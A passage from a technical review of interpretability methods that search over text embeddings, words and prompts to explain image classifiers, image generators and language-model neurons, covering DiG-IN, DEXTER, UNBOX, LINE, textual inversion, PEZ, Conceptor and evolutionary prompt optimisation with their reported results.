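Augustin and colleagues compared a standard ImageNet classifier with one built from CLIP, which picks the class name whose text vector is closest to the image's vector. The search found that the CLIP classifier labelled waffles "waffle iron", stone bridges "steel arch bridge" and a spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon". It also labelled the words "space bar" on a starry background as the keyboard key. In each case the picture matches parts of the class name without showing the object. Replacing the second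 classifier with another hardly changed the errors.

They then looked for real photographs with the same content, to rule out the image generator as the cause of the errors. They found many that confirmed the bridge and spoon errors, but only a few for "space bar", and the standard classifier also misclassified some of the waffle photographs. The bridge error occurs in ImageNet itself, where the CLIP classifier labels 14% of the test photographs of viaducts "steel arch bridge". When Augustin and colleagues edited such photographs until the label changed to "viaduct", the shape of the arch changed, which suggests that the classifier uses that shape to distinguish the two classes.

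### Neurons that a word describes badly

DiG-IN also gives some evidence that embeddings can describe things that words miss. To visualise a neuron, Augustin and colleagues had a vision-language model list the objects in the five training photographs that activated it most. They generated eight pictures for each object and started the optimisation from the object name that worked best. For several neurons in one ImageNet classifier that name was "water", but pictures generated from the word alone activated some of them only weakly. After optimisation, the pictures activated the neurons more than the best training photographs did. Four of these neurons each responded strongly to only one kind of water, and the kind was different for each neuron.

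It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from optimising the text embedding, because DiG-IN adjusts the starting noise as well. A longer phrase might also have done better than the single word. Still, the search found a distinction that the starting word didn't express. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) instead uses a vision-language model to draw up a fixed hierarchy of attributes and tests those, without optimising embeddings. This avoids the computation needed for a search, but the explanation will miss any feature that isn't in the hierarchy.

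DiG-IN can also start from a real photograph. Augustin and colleagues found inputs that made Stable Diffusion reproduce the photograph, then raised or lowered one neuron's activation while penalising changes to the object. For "fiddler crab", raising the activation of a neuron that Salient ImageNet lists as spurious added sand, and lowering it removed the sand. The class probability changed dramatically even though the crab hardly changed.

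Augustin and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's heatmap fell outside the object in these edited pictures for eight neurons. The share was 77% to 86% for the four neurons that Salient ImageNet lists as spurious and 31% to 50% for the four it lists as core. This agrees with the annotators, though the sample is very small. Augustin and colleagues point out that their penalty raises the share for both groups because it forces the search to make changes in the background.

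In their most direct test, they started with a picture of a fireboat and maximised a combination of neurons that earlier work had identified as a spurious feature of "great white shark". The surface of the water changed and the classifier's answer became "great white shark", although the boat was still there and no part of a shark had appeared. The new answer shows that the water is enough, without anyone having to judge what a heatmap covers. The same procedure could help settle the labels that Pennisi and colleagues dispute.

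The extra freedom has drawbacks. DiG-IN takes much more computation than ordinary image generation, and it shows only one concept per neuron even if the neuron responds to several. It also depends on what Stable Diffusion can draw. When Augustin and colleagues tried to turn a picture into a Clumber, a breed of spaniel, Stable Diffusion drew a person because it did not associate the name with dogs, and the optimisation could not correct the error.

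### Does the text get in the way?

Optimised embeddings have had a harder time with features from the middle of a network. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that text is a bottleneck for such features. They say that a good explanation of a feature is a collection of pictures that excites it to a chosen average level and otherwise stays as close as possible to natural images. If $p$ is the distribution of natural images and $s$ the feature's activation, the best such collection has the distribution

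$$q^*(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where a larger $\beta$ favours pictures with higher activation. A search over prompts can reach only the distributions $Q$ that some prompt produces. Using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another, and taking the generator's own distribution as $p$, Zhou and colleagues show that

$$\min_{q\in Q}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) - \mathrm{KL}(q^*\|\,p) \;\ge\; \inf_{q\in Q}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)$$

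with both searches over $Q$ limited to distributions that reach the required activation. In words, the pictures from a prompt must depart further from natural images than necessary, by at least the distance between the ideal collection and the nearest one that a prompt can produce. This would hold for any restricted set of distributions, so the inequality alone doesn't tell us whether the loss is large. A soft prompt can lie between words, and one with many free vectors restricts the search less than DiffExplainer's single token does.

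They also object to adding a class objective when the aim is to explain an internal feature, as DiffExplainer does in its test for spurious neurons. When they held a feature's activation roughly constant and increased a CLIP score for how well the picture matched a fixed text, the picture's content changed greatly. DiffExplainer's class term uses a classifier's output rather than CLIP, but the result fits the suspicion that this term shapes much of what DiffExplainer generates for a neuron.

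Their alternative, EnergyDPS, uses no prompt. In each denoising round, it estimates the finished picture, calculates how a small change would raise the feature's activation, and shifts the unfinished picture in that direction. Zhou and colleagues compared it with DiffExplainer and with MACO, the pixel method that fixes the strength of each frequency, on 100 sparse features from one layer of DINOv3, an image model trained without labels. They tuned each method to reach a similar activation. Four people rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of four pictures conveyed a shared idea, without knowing which method had made them. QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic measures of image quality, and higher is better for both.

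| Method | Average activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.4228 | 4.4869 | 1.92 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.3259 | 6.7460 | 1.95 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.5791 | 6.7821 | 2.92 |

DiffExplainer's prompts excited these features almost as strongly as the other two methods did. But people couldn't tell from its pictures what the features were, and rated the pictures about as low as MACO's. The advantage in legibility that DiffExplainer claims for class outputs seems to disappear for these features. The comparison covers one layer of one model, and the designers of the winning method ran it, so it would be worth repeating elsewhere. Still, it suggests that a generator can supply natural-looking pictures without using a text embedding.

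DEXTER moves in the other direction, towards more language, by searching over real words. Carnemolla worked on it with all five of the researchers who developed DiffExplainer. It keeps DiffExplainer's two kinds of target, a hidden neuron's activation and the logarithm of a class probability.

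## The case for searching over real words

An explanation made of ordinary words is easy for other people to check. DiffExplainer's search for the "padlock" output ended at an embedding that produces images of wood patterns. If it had ended at the word "wood", a sceptic could type that word into any image generator, or photograph a plank, and run the resulting image through the classifier.

Carnemolla and colleagues used DEXTER to find words for the two classes of a Waterbirds classifier. They ran the search four times per class, each time excluding the words already found. The landbird searches returned "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard", and the waterbird searches returned "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor". Neither list includes a bird, so a reader who has never seen the dataset could guess that the classifier relies on the background. But a two-class classifier must assign every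 picture to one class or the other, so a high landbird score for a fence could simply mean that the picture contains no water.

DEXTER needs the classifier's weights because it follows a derivative. UNBOX needs only the classifier's output probabilities. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) needs the activation of the neuron it explains, but no derivative.

### Filling gaps in a sentence

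DEXTER starts from a sentence with one gap, "a picture of a ___", or with six, "a picture of a ___ with ___ and ___ and ___ and ___ and ___". The gaps are filled by BERT, a language model trained to predict missing words. On its own, BERT would fill them with whatever usually follows "a picture of a", which has nothing to do with the classifier. Carnemolla and colleagues therefore put a learnable vector of 768 numbers in front of the sentence, and the search changes only this vector. The vector is a soft prompt, but it goes only to BERT, not to the image generator.

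Each step of the search runs as follows:

1. BERT reads the vector and the sentence, and scores all 30,522 entries in its vocabulary for each gap.
2. A procedure called Gumbel-softmax picks one word per gap.
3. A fixed table converts each word from BERT's numbering to CLIP's.
4. Stable Diffusion draws one picture from the completed sentence, in four denoising rounds.
5. The classifier scores the picture, and the derivative of that score travels back through all these stages to the vector.

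Picking a word is the awkward part. Suppose BERT scores "flower" at 2, "bee" at 1 and "fence" at 0. Taking the highest score always gives "flower", and a slight change to the scores changes nothing, so the derivative is zero. Gumbel-softmax, which two groups of researchers published in 2017, first adds a random number to each score:

$$\tilde o_j=\frac{\exp\big((l_j+g_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big((l_k+g_k)/\tau\big)},\qquad g_j=-\log(-\log u_j)$$

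Here $l_j$ is BERT's score for word $j$, $u_j$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is a temperature, which DEXTER leaves at 1. Because of how the noise is distributed, word $j$ has the highest noisy score with probability proportional to $e^{l_j}$. In the example, the search picks "flower" about 67% of the time, "bee" 24% and "fence" 9%, so it keeps trying alternatives.

DEXTER replaces $\tilde o$ with a vector that has a 1 for the winning word and 0 everywhere else, so the generator receives a real word. It then computes the derivative as if it had used $\tilde o$, which varies smoothly with the scores. If a slightly more bee-like prompt would have raised the class score, the update raises the score for "bee", even though the generator drew only a flower. The derivative is approximate because it treats the prompt as a blend of words, which the generator never received.

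Multiplying by a matrix $M$ of zeros and ones converts BERT's vocabulary to CLIP's. $M$ has a row for each BERT token and a column for each CLIP token. If a token is in both vocabularies, its row has a single 1, in the column for the same token. The vocabularies overlap only partly, and a BERT token with no counterpart has a row of zeros. Choosing such a token would give CLIP a vector of zeros, which produces no useful image, so the search moves away from it.

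### Why DEXTER keeps a memory

In early trials the derivative was too weak. By the time it had passed back from the classifier through the generator, CLIP's text encoder and BERT, it was so small that the search slowed down or never settled. Carnemolla and colleagues added a second objective with a shorter route. For each gap $i$, DEXTER remembers the word that has done best so far, called the pseudo-label $y_i$, and rewards BERT for predicting it:

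$$L=\sum_{k} l_{\mathrm{act}}(n_k)\;-\;\sum_{i}\log s_{i,y_i}$$

The first sum is the activation objective for the target neurons $n_k$, and $s_{i,y_i}$ is BERT's probability for the remembered word. The second sum depends only on BERT's output, so its derivative with respect to the vector can be computed without backpropagating through a picture. A researcher can also link each gap to its own subset of the target neurons, so that each word describes a different part of the network's response.

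One picture is poor evidence about a word, since a lucky draw of the generator's noise can make a bad word look good. DEXTER therefore stores the losses that each word has produced. A new word replaces the remembered one only if its average loss over all its appearances,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}^{(j)},$$

is below the best value recorded so far. This helps only from a word's second appearance onwards. A word drawn once has an average of one picture, and a lucky picture can still win.

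The sequence of remembered words shows how the search moves. For "patio", it ran from "head", "book" and "man" through "tree", "window", "house", "courtyard" and "terrace" to "patio". For "grocery store", it ran through "fan", "coffin" and "factory" to "sale", which would not help a reader much. When the researchers gave the patio search a misleading first word, it ended at "residence". Like the other searches, this one can reach different peaks from different starting points.

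Giving BERT more learnable vectors made the results worse. Across eight classes, the average activation score was 87.75% with one vector, 59.75% with three and 44.50% with ten. Carnemolla and colleagues explain that extra vectors enlarge the search space and dilute an already weak signal from the classifier.

### How strongly the words excite the classifier

Carnemolla and colleagues tested the finished prompts on 30 classes from Salient ImageNet. The annotators had labelled all five main neurons as spurious for 15 of these classes and as core for the other 15. The researchers generated 100 pictures per class from each kind of prompt. The table shows the activation scores on Robust ResNet-50 in per cent.

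| Prompt | Spurious classes | Core classes | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name alone | 43.06 | 86.40 | 64.73 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.20 | 78.53 | 59.87 |
| Captions from DiffExplainer | 33.20 | 47.66 | 39.83 |
| DEXTER | 63.00 | 87.86 | 75.43 |

DEXTER beats the class name by 20 points on the spurious classes, but by only 1.5 points on the core classes. The classifier recognised none of the 100 pictures generated from "a picture of a puck", presumably because they lacked the ice and players that surround pucks in the training photographs. One would expect a search to help here, because a person who knows the class name would not think to add the ice and players without already suspecting the bias. ChatGPT's longer descriptions did slightly worse than the bare name, so extra words don't help by themselves.

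DEXTER's scores on the spurious classes vary widely around the average, with a standard deviation of 31 points. Some classes reached 100%, while others stayed near 20%.

The DiffExplainer row needs more caution because it measures captions, whereas DiffExplainer optimises an embedding, which may excite the classifier far more than any caption of its results. Zaigrajew and colleagues compared pictures that the methods made for single neurons. DiffExplainer's pictures often produced higher activations than LINE's, and LINE's produced higher activations than DEXTER's on average. They suspect that part of DiffExplainer's advantage comes from visual noise that optimisation with derivatives can exploit but people can't interpret. The table therefore shows that DEXTER finds better words, but it doesn't show that words excite the classifier more than embeddings do.

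Adding the memory (the second objective) raised the six-gap sentence's average from 11.83% to 75.43%, and the one-gap sentence's from 23.73% to 43.93%. Six gaps can describe a whole scene, but each is another chance for a stray word to spoil the picture. This may be why six gaps did worse than one until the search could retain good words. A single word found by DEXTER still did worse than the class name. Some class names, such as "space bar", don't fit into one word.

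Carnemolla and colleagues did not run the opposite test, with the memory but without the classifier's derivative. DEXTER samples words, stores the best and makes BERT more likely to produce them again, which could work to some extent without the derivative. DEXTER needs access to the weights because it uses the derivative, but we can't tell how much of the 75.43% depends on it.

### From fifty captions to a report

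A few words still explain little, so DEXTER's last stage produces a written report. It collects 50 pictures that the classifier assigned to the target class, using the six-gap sentence for up to 5,000 steps. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model that accepts images and text, captions each picture in one sentence. It is told to describe only what is visible and to give the age and ethnicity of any person shown.

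A second copy of GPT-4o mini receives the class name, the list of captions and a short explanation of how the pictures were made. It writes a report on the attributes that the classifier seems to use, and must end by stating whether the class is biased and why. Carnemolla and colleagues set the temperature to 0.2 to make the model's output less random and so reduce made-up details.

The second model has only captions of pictures that the classifier accepted, without the pictures themselves or the classifier's scores. If 45 of the 50 captions for "miniskirt" mention young women, the classifier may respond to young women, or the generator may draw them whenever the prompt mentions a miniskirt. Captions of rejected pictures would help distinguish the two, because young women would appear in those as well if the generator was responsible. The model also has the class name, so its report could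 reflect its existing associations with miniskirts rather than the captions. A DEXTER report is best read as a list of hypotheses, and another person can rerun the prompts behind it.

### Searching with a probability and no derivative

Many companies offer a classifier only as an online service that returns probabilities, and then there is no derivative to follow. *UNBOX* replaces it with two language-model agents. The search begins with the prompt "a picture of a random object". FLUX.1-schnell, a newer generator than Stable Diffusion 1.4, draws a picture $x_t$ from the current prompt, and the classifier returns $s_t$, its probability for the target class. UNBOX derives two quantities from this number. The first is the trend, which compares the new probability with a running average of earlier ones:

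$$T_t=s_t-\bar s_{t-1},\qquad \bar s_{t-1}=\alpha s_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\,\bar s_{t-2}$$

A change of more than 0.0001 counts as up or down, and anything smaller as flat. The second quantity is the intensity, which measures how far the probability is from a threshold:

$$I_t=\max\{0,\;0.01-s_t\}$$

UNBOX sorts the intensity into three levels, for strong, moderate or very small edits. The level for very small edits starts at a probability of 0.01, which is ten times the 0.001 that a classifier with 1,000 classes would give each class if it guessed at random.

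A lookup table converts the two results into a one-sentence instruction. If the probability has risen and is close to the threshold, the instruction is to "keep going in the direction with micro adjustments". If it has risen but remains below 0.001, the instruction is to change the subject and setting drastically.

A feedback agent receives the current prompt and this instruction and writes a critique. After three steps without improvement, it should switch to a different subject or scene. A second agent, the updater, applies the critique and returns a new prompt of at most 20 words. Both agents are copies of gpt-oss-120b, a language model whose weights OpenAI has released. Neither receives the class name, so if the search for an output arrives at "snorkel", it did so by following the classifier's probabilities.

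A search over real words gets only one score per picture, whereas a derivative would show how to change every number in an embedding. A language-model agent chooses the next prompt using general knowledge learned from text. If snow raises the score, the agent may try skis, huskies or a sled, because these words often appear together in ordinary text. The search is efficient when the classifier's associations resemble human ones, but associations that the language model would never suggest are much harder to find.

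### Testing the words one at a time

UNBOX also depends on memory. It stores any prompt that scores at least 0.01 as a good prompt. It then splits the prompt into words, drops those with no content, such as "the" and "and", and generates a picture from each remaining word by itself. UNBOX keeps a list of the five words whose pictures get the highest class probabilities. The feedback agent receives this list, the good prompts, and the last ten prompts with their critiques. When the search ends, the list is the explanation.

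The single-word checks remove words that appear in a successful prompt but don't contribute to its score. If "a husky pulling a sled past a red barn" scores well for "dog sled", the check should show that "barn" contributes nothing. The list also preserves alternatives. The search may end with a prompt about huskies, but "snow" and "sled" stay on the list because each scored well alone.

The same checks score each word alone, so they discard combinations. In the bee example, a neuron might need both the insect and the flower, and then neither word would score well alone, even though the prompt containing both did. The check described in *UNBOX* also uses one picture per word, without the averaging that DEXTER applies, so the ranking depends more on chance.

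In an ablation on ten classes, *UNBOX* compares the five words with the class name, with keywords taken from captions of training photographs, and with validation photographs of the class. Higher values are better in each column.

| Version | Class name | Training captions | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend only | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Trend and intensity | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Trend, intensity and store of good prompts and words | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

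Adding the intensity improved only one of the three measures, while adding the store improved all of them by a wide margin. No version has the store without the intensity, so the intensity may contribute little once the store is in place. The ten classes also seem to have been easy. On the full set of 30, the complete system scored 0.64 against the class names for a ResNet-50 and 0.49 for a vision transformer. Still, as in DEXTER's ablation, a search through language went badly until it had a record of what had worked.

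UNBOX fails on the class "howler monkey". Many ImageNet photographs of these monkeys show dense foliage, and the classifier seems to use fine patterns of leaf texture and shape that are hard to put into words. Rewriting the prompt then hardly changes the probability, so the trend becomes mostly noise and the search moves without clear direction.

### A scoreboard for one neuron

Unlike a class output, a hidden neuron has no name or probability. LINE searches for a label for one hidden neuron at a time. It first runs 50 photographs of each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes through the network and averages the neuron's activation for each class. It puts the five class names with the highest averages on a scoreboard, and adds five random ones for variety. LINE then rescores all ten names on generated pictures, so that their scores can be compared with later ones.

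Each of the ten rounds has the same four steps:

1. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept of one to three words, with a brief reason. It also gets a list of its earlier proposals, which it should not repeat.
2. Stable Diffusion XL draws five realistic photos of the concept, with varied camera angles and lighting.
3. The target network processes the pictures, and LINE records the neuron's activation for each.
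4. The average of the five activations becomes the concept's score on the scoreboard.

After the tenth round, the language model receives the three best concepts and proposes a more general one that covers them. LINE scores the new concept the same way, and the highest-scoring concept becomes the label.

Zaigrajew and colleagues give a full record for neuron 1255 of a ResNet-50 trained to recognise scenes. The best starting labels were "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72) and "barbell" (0.62). The language model proposed "flat surface" as the common element, but this scored only 0.11. Its next proposal, "weightlifting", scored 1.46, and nothing in the remaining seven rounds scored nearly as high. The final summary, "table-based exercise", scored 0.66.

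The search also wasted three of its ten rounds on "parallel bars", "dumbbell" and "barbell", which were on the scoreboard from the start. Once "weightlifting" had scored highest, the search stayed with gym equipment and never returned to the pool table, although a neuron that responds to both may be detecting two unrelated things. Someone who saw only the final label would miss that possibility, which is why Zaigrajew and colleagues advise auditors to report the whole scoreboard. When they doubled the number of rounds for two networks, the best scores rose quickly up to the fifth or sixth round, more slowly up to the fifteenth, and very little after that.

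### Labels from existing photographs

The main alternative to searching for a prompt is to describe existing images that activate the neuron. As Zaigrajew and colleagues summarise these methods, CLIP-Dissect (2023) uses CLIP to compare such images with a fixed list of candidate words and returns the best match. Describe-and-Dissect (2025) crops the most active regions, has one model caption them and another condense the captions into candidate labels, then generates pictures of those candidates to choose among them. MAIA (2024) gives a language model that can process images tools for selecting, generating and editing pictures, so it can use both existing and constructed images. Real photographs avoid the biases that an image generator adds to the evidence. But they bring back the problem of the bird on a branch, because a captioning model will mention both even if the neuron responds to only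 one.

Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with two of these rivals on 100 neurons from each of six networks, using two measures. The first, AUC, is the probability that a generated picture of the label activates the neuron more strongly than a random photograph does. The second is the correlation, across a whole photo collection, between the neuron's activation and how well each photograph matches the label according to SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP.

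| Method | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 0.041 |
| LINE, best starting label only | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| LINE, top three labels joined | 0.96 | 0.072 |

The AUC favours LINE because it is computed on pictures from the same generator that LINE used to choose its labels. The correlation is computed only on photographs, and the ten rounds of search barely improve it over the best class name from the starting scoreboard. The starting label scored higher than the search result for three of the six networks. The language model's proposals ranked first at the end for about a quarter of the neurons. Joining the top three labels raised the correlation much more than searching did, which suggests that many of these neurons respond to several things and that one label is too few.

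The rival methods also did better on some networks than their averages suggest. Describe-and-Dissect had the highest correlation on both scene-recognition networks, and a software bug lowered its results on the two transformers. All the correlations are low, so even the best label predicts little about a neuron's behaviour on ordinary photographs.

Labels made of words also let readers see where methods disagree. Zaigrajew and colleagues ran LINE and DEXTER on the same neurons of Robust ResNet-50. For the five main neurons of "daisy", DEXTER returned "flower" once and "daisy" four times, while LINE returned "sulphur-crested cockatoo", "ground beetle", "spiny", "daisy" and "tick spider". Zaigrajew and colleagues describe the two sets of labels as strongly aligned for classes that depend on core features. That is fair for "rifle", where "pistol" pairs with "revolver", but hard to accept for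 "daisy". The cockatoo and the flower are both white and yellow, so those two labels could describe one feature. Anyone with access to the network could test this by generating images of white flowers, yellow flowers and white birds and comparing the activations. The test would be much harder to set up if the two methods had returned embeddings.

### Access and cost

| | DEXTER | UNBOX | LINE |
|---|---|---|---|
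| Needs from the target network | Weights and derivatives | Class probabilities | Activation of the chosen neuron |
| Needs photographs | No | No | Yes, for the starting scoreboard |
| Explains | A class or a neuron | A class | A neuron |
| Reported time | About 10 minutes per class | Up to 1,000 steps of about 15 seconds | 381 to 534 seconds per neuron |
| Hardware | Three H100 processors | Two H100 processors | A100 and H100 processors |

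UNBOX is by far the slowest in the worst case. At 15 seconds per step, 1,000 steps take more than four hours for one class, though the search stops early once the classifier has assigned ten consecutive pictures to the target class. For all 1,000 ImageNet classes, DEXTER would take about a week at the reported speed and UNBOX up to 174 days. Each UNBOX step also sends at least one picture to the classifier, which adds to the cost if the service charges per query.

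Drawing pictures takes 88% of LINE's time, so a faster generator would help more than a faster language model. Zaigrajew and colleagues note that methods without derivatives can use a new generator as soon as it appears, because they need only its pictures. DEXTER has to pass a derivative through every component, which takes a lot of memory and in practice has limited it to older generators. It is still the faster way to explain a class for someone who has the weights, at ten minutes per class. UNBOX is mainly useful to an outside auditor who has only the probabilities.

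## Optimised prompts as explanations of generative models

The searches described so far use an image generator to explain another network. Researchers have used similar searches to explain image generators themselves, as well as language models. Because an image generator has no class score to maximise, they search for text from which it can reproduce a chosen set of pictures. With a language model, they can still maximise the activation of a neuron or latent, and they don't need pictures because these respond to text.

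### Learning a new word from a few pictures

Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, introduced a method called textual inversion. A user supplies three to five pictures of one thing, such as their own teapot. The method adds a made-up word, $S_*$, to the vocabulary and starts it off with the embedding of a rough one-word description, such as "sculpture". It then adjusts this embedding $v$ to lower the generator's own training loss:

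$$v_*=\arg\min_v \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_s,s,\tau(y_v))\rVert^2$$

Here $z_s$ is one of the user's pictures with noise added, and $y_v$ is a neutral sentence containing the new word, such as "A photo of $S_*$". The generator predicts the noise $\epsilon$ more accurately when the prompt contains information about the object in the picture. Training changes only $v$, not the generator's weights. Learning one word takes 5,000 steps, or about two hours.

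Gal and colleagues compared the learned words with human descriptions. They showed people four pictures of an object and asked for a description, of up to 12 or up to 30 words, that would let an artist recreate it. The descriptions covered the most prominent features but left out details such as the colour pattern on a teapot, which the learned word reproduced better. Pictures generated from the learned word resembled the originals about as closely as the originals resembled one another, as measured by CLIP. Gal and colleagues warn that CLIP is not very sensitive to shape, and that their method can miss an object's precise shape.

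Gal and colleagues also found that embeddings close to those of real words worked well in new sentences, such as "A photo of $S_*$ on the moon", but lost some of the object's detail. Embeddings far from any real word kept the detail, but the generator responded poorly to the rest of the sentence. The 1,200 rankings they collected from people showed the same trade-off.

Textual inversion shows that the generator's input space can represent things that people struggle to describe in 30 words. As an explanation, it has two weaknesses. People cannot read the embedding, and the embedding represents the user's teapot rather than anything the generator already associates with the word "teapot".

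### Keeping a continuous copy of a hard prompt

PEZ, the method that Wen and colleagues describe in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, produces prompts made of real tokens. The simplest way to do this would be to take a gradient step and then move each vector to the nearest token in the vocabulary, but that search can get stuck. If two tokens lie at 0 and 1 on a line, and each step moves a vector that starts at 0 by 0.1 towards 1, rounding after every step always returns it to 0.

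PEZ keeps a continuous copy $P$ of the prompt, which it does not round until the end. At each step it computes the gradient for the rounded prompt $P'$ but applies it to the copy:

$$P'=\mathrm{Proj}(P),\qquad P\leftarrow P-\gamma\,\nabla_{P'}L(P')$$

In the example, the copy moves to 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and after six steps it is nearer to 1, so the token changes. Wen and colleagues took the idea from methods for training networks whose weights can have only a few values.

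To find a prompt for a picture $x$, PEZ minimises

$$L=1-\cos\big(f(P'),\,g(x)\big)$$

where $f$ and $g$ are CLIP's text and image encoders. The diffusion model plays no part in the search, which saves a lot of computation. But this also limits what the prompt can explain. PEZ finds the text that CLIP matches to the picture, and the result applies to Stable Diffusion only because the version used, Stable Diffusion 2, has the same text encoder.

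Wen and colleagues generated pictures from the finished prompts and used a larger CLIP model, which had played no part in the search, to score their similarity to the originals. A score of 1 would mean that the CLIP vectors for both pictures point in the same direction. They also tested CLIP Interrogator, a tool that adds phrases from a bank of more than 100,000 to an automatic caption.

| Method | Tokens | Web images | CelebA faces |
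|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 8 | 0.697 | 0.602 |
| CLIP Interrogator | about 77 | 0.707 | 0.558 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 8 | 0.539 | 0.360 |
| Soft prompt | 8 | 0.408 | 0.451 |

The soft prompt did worse than PEZ even though it can take any value, including those that PEZ finds. This is probably because it found vectors that match the picture according to the smaller CLIP model but are unlike the inputs Stable Diffusion learned to draw from. PEZ had a milder version of this problem when it used more tokens. Adding tokens always lowered the loss during the search, but beyond about 16 tokens the generated pictures became less like the target.

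PEZ's prompts mix words with gibberish. One for a photograph of a camp at night included "milkyway" and "campfire", which describe the scene, alongside strings that mean nothing to a reader.

### Writing a concept as a mixture of words

Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, start from pictures that the generator itself produces, so their results concern its existing concepts. Their method, Conceptor, generates 100 pictures from a prompt such as "a president". It then looks for a weighted mixture of vocabulary tokens that can stand in for the concept:

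$$w^*=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i w_i,\qquad \alpha_i\ge 0$$

Learning a separate weight for every token in CLIP's vocabulary would be difficult. Conceptor instead trains a small network that takes a token's embedding and returns its weight, so tokens with similar embeddings tend to get similar weights. The objective has two parts:

$$L=L_{\mathrm{rec}}+\lambda\,\big(1-\cos(w^*,w^*_N)\big)$$

$L_{\mathrm{rec}}$ is the same denoising loss as in textual inversion, computed on the 100 pictures. The vector $w^*_N$ is the mixture of all the tokens, while $w^*$ mixes only the 50 tokens with the largest weights. The second term, with $\lambda=0.001$, encourages this smaller mixture to represent the full one.

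For "a president", the mixture includes "Trump". When Chefer and colleagues removed this token and kept everything else the same, the president in the picture came to resemble Obama. They conclude that the generator blends well-known individuals to draw a typical president. Similarly, the main tokens for "a rapper" include "Tupac" and "Drake".

Conceptor can also explain a single picture. It removes a token from the mixture and generates the picture again from the same noise. If the CLIP similarity between the two pictures is above 95%, it leaves the token out. For one picture of a snake, only "twisted" and "gecko" remained. Szokalski and Modrzejewski's optimised images, by contrast, explain individual features inside such a generator.

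Chefer and colleagues tested faithfulness by generating pictures of 188 concepts from new noise, once with the concept's name and once with each method's substitute for it.

| Substitute for the name | CLIP similarity (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Caption from BLIP-2 | 78.7 | 23.7 |
| PEZ | 79.1 | 18.2 |
| Conceptor | 86.2 | 9.8 |

The FID between two sets of pictures generated from the names themselves was 7.1, so Conceptor came close to the best possible result. Part of its lead over PEZ may come from having 50 weighted tokens. On a subset of concepts, all professions, cutting the mixture to ten tokens lowered the CLIP similarity from 87.0 to 82.9. Learning the weights directly, without the small network, lowered it to 78.0.

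These results show that the mixture is enough to reproduce the pictures, but not that the generator composes "president" from those tokens. The vocabulary has far more tokens than an embedding has dimensions, so many different mixtures can add up to nearly the same vector. Chefer and colleagues repeated the search with three sets of pictures and starting points, and 72% to 80% of the ten main tokens stayed the same. The lists are therefore reproducible, but the small network may arrive at the same mixture each time even though others would work as well.

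Changing one token's weight and watching the picture change is better evidence than the list of tokens, because it shows what the token does. The list alone can mislead. In the mixture for "bridge", the token "link" adds a solid span between the two sides, but by itself it produces a picture of Link, a video-game character.

The claims about hidden bias need this kind of check most. The mixture for "secretary" includes "wife", "girl" and "ladies", and the pictures show whether the generator draws secretaries as women. The mixture for "journalist" includes "jews", an association that Chefer and colleagues say is not necessarily visible. If changing a token's weight makes no visible difference, the pictures are no evidence that the association affects what the generator draws.

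A user study tested the plausibility of Conceptor's explanations, but not their faithfulness to the model. Participants saw six pictures of a concept and chose the list of words that best described the pictures. They chose Conceptor's list in 70% of the 160 responses, the caption in 26.9% and PEZ in 3.1%.

### Why text resists gradient search

In a language model, the input to optimise is text. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) describe two obstacles to this in *Fluent dreaming for language models*. First, text is discrete, so it cannot be changed in small steps. Earlier researchers optimised continuous embeddings and then replaced each with the nearest token, which could lose much of the activation. Second, fluent language makes up a tiny part of all possible token sequences, so a search for activation alone produces gibberish, much as an unconstrained search over pixels produces noise.

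A derivative can still suggest which token to try next. Looking up token $i$ in the embedding table $W$ has no derivative, because the lookup can't return something between two rows. But the same result comes from multiplying $W$ by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in position $i$ and 0 everywhere else. Multiplication does have a derivative. It estimates how the activation $f$ would change if a little of any other token were mixed in. Replacing token $i$ with token $j$ should therefore change the activation by roughly

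$$f(t_{i\to j})-f(t)\approx (w_j-w_i)\cdot\nabla_{w}f$$

where $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the two embeddings and $\nabla_w f$ is the derivative at that position in the prompt. One backward pass through the model gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary at every position.

The estimate is accurate for a small step, but swapping a whole token is a large one. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, therefore uses the estimate only to shortlist replacements. GCG picks a position at random, samples candidates from the tokens with the best estimates, runs each new prompt through the model, keeps the one that scores best, and repeats.

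### Trading activation against fluency

GCG has no reason to prefer readable text. Thompson and colleagues added one in Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which maximises

$$L_\lambda(t)=f(t)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}H\big(m(t_{\le i}),\,t_{i+1}\big)$$

Here $t$ is a prompt of $n$ tokens and $m(t_{\le i})$ is a language model's prediction for the next token, given the first $i$ tokens. The cross-entropy $H$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that $m$ assigned to the token that follows. Its average is low for predictable text and high for gibberish. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average cross-entropy.

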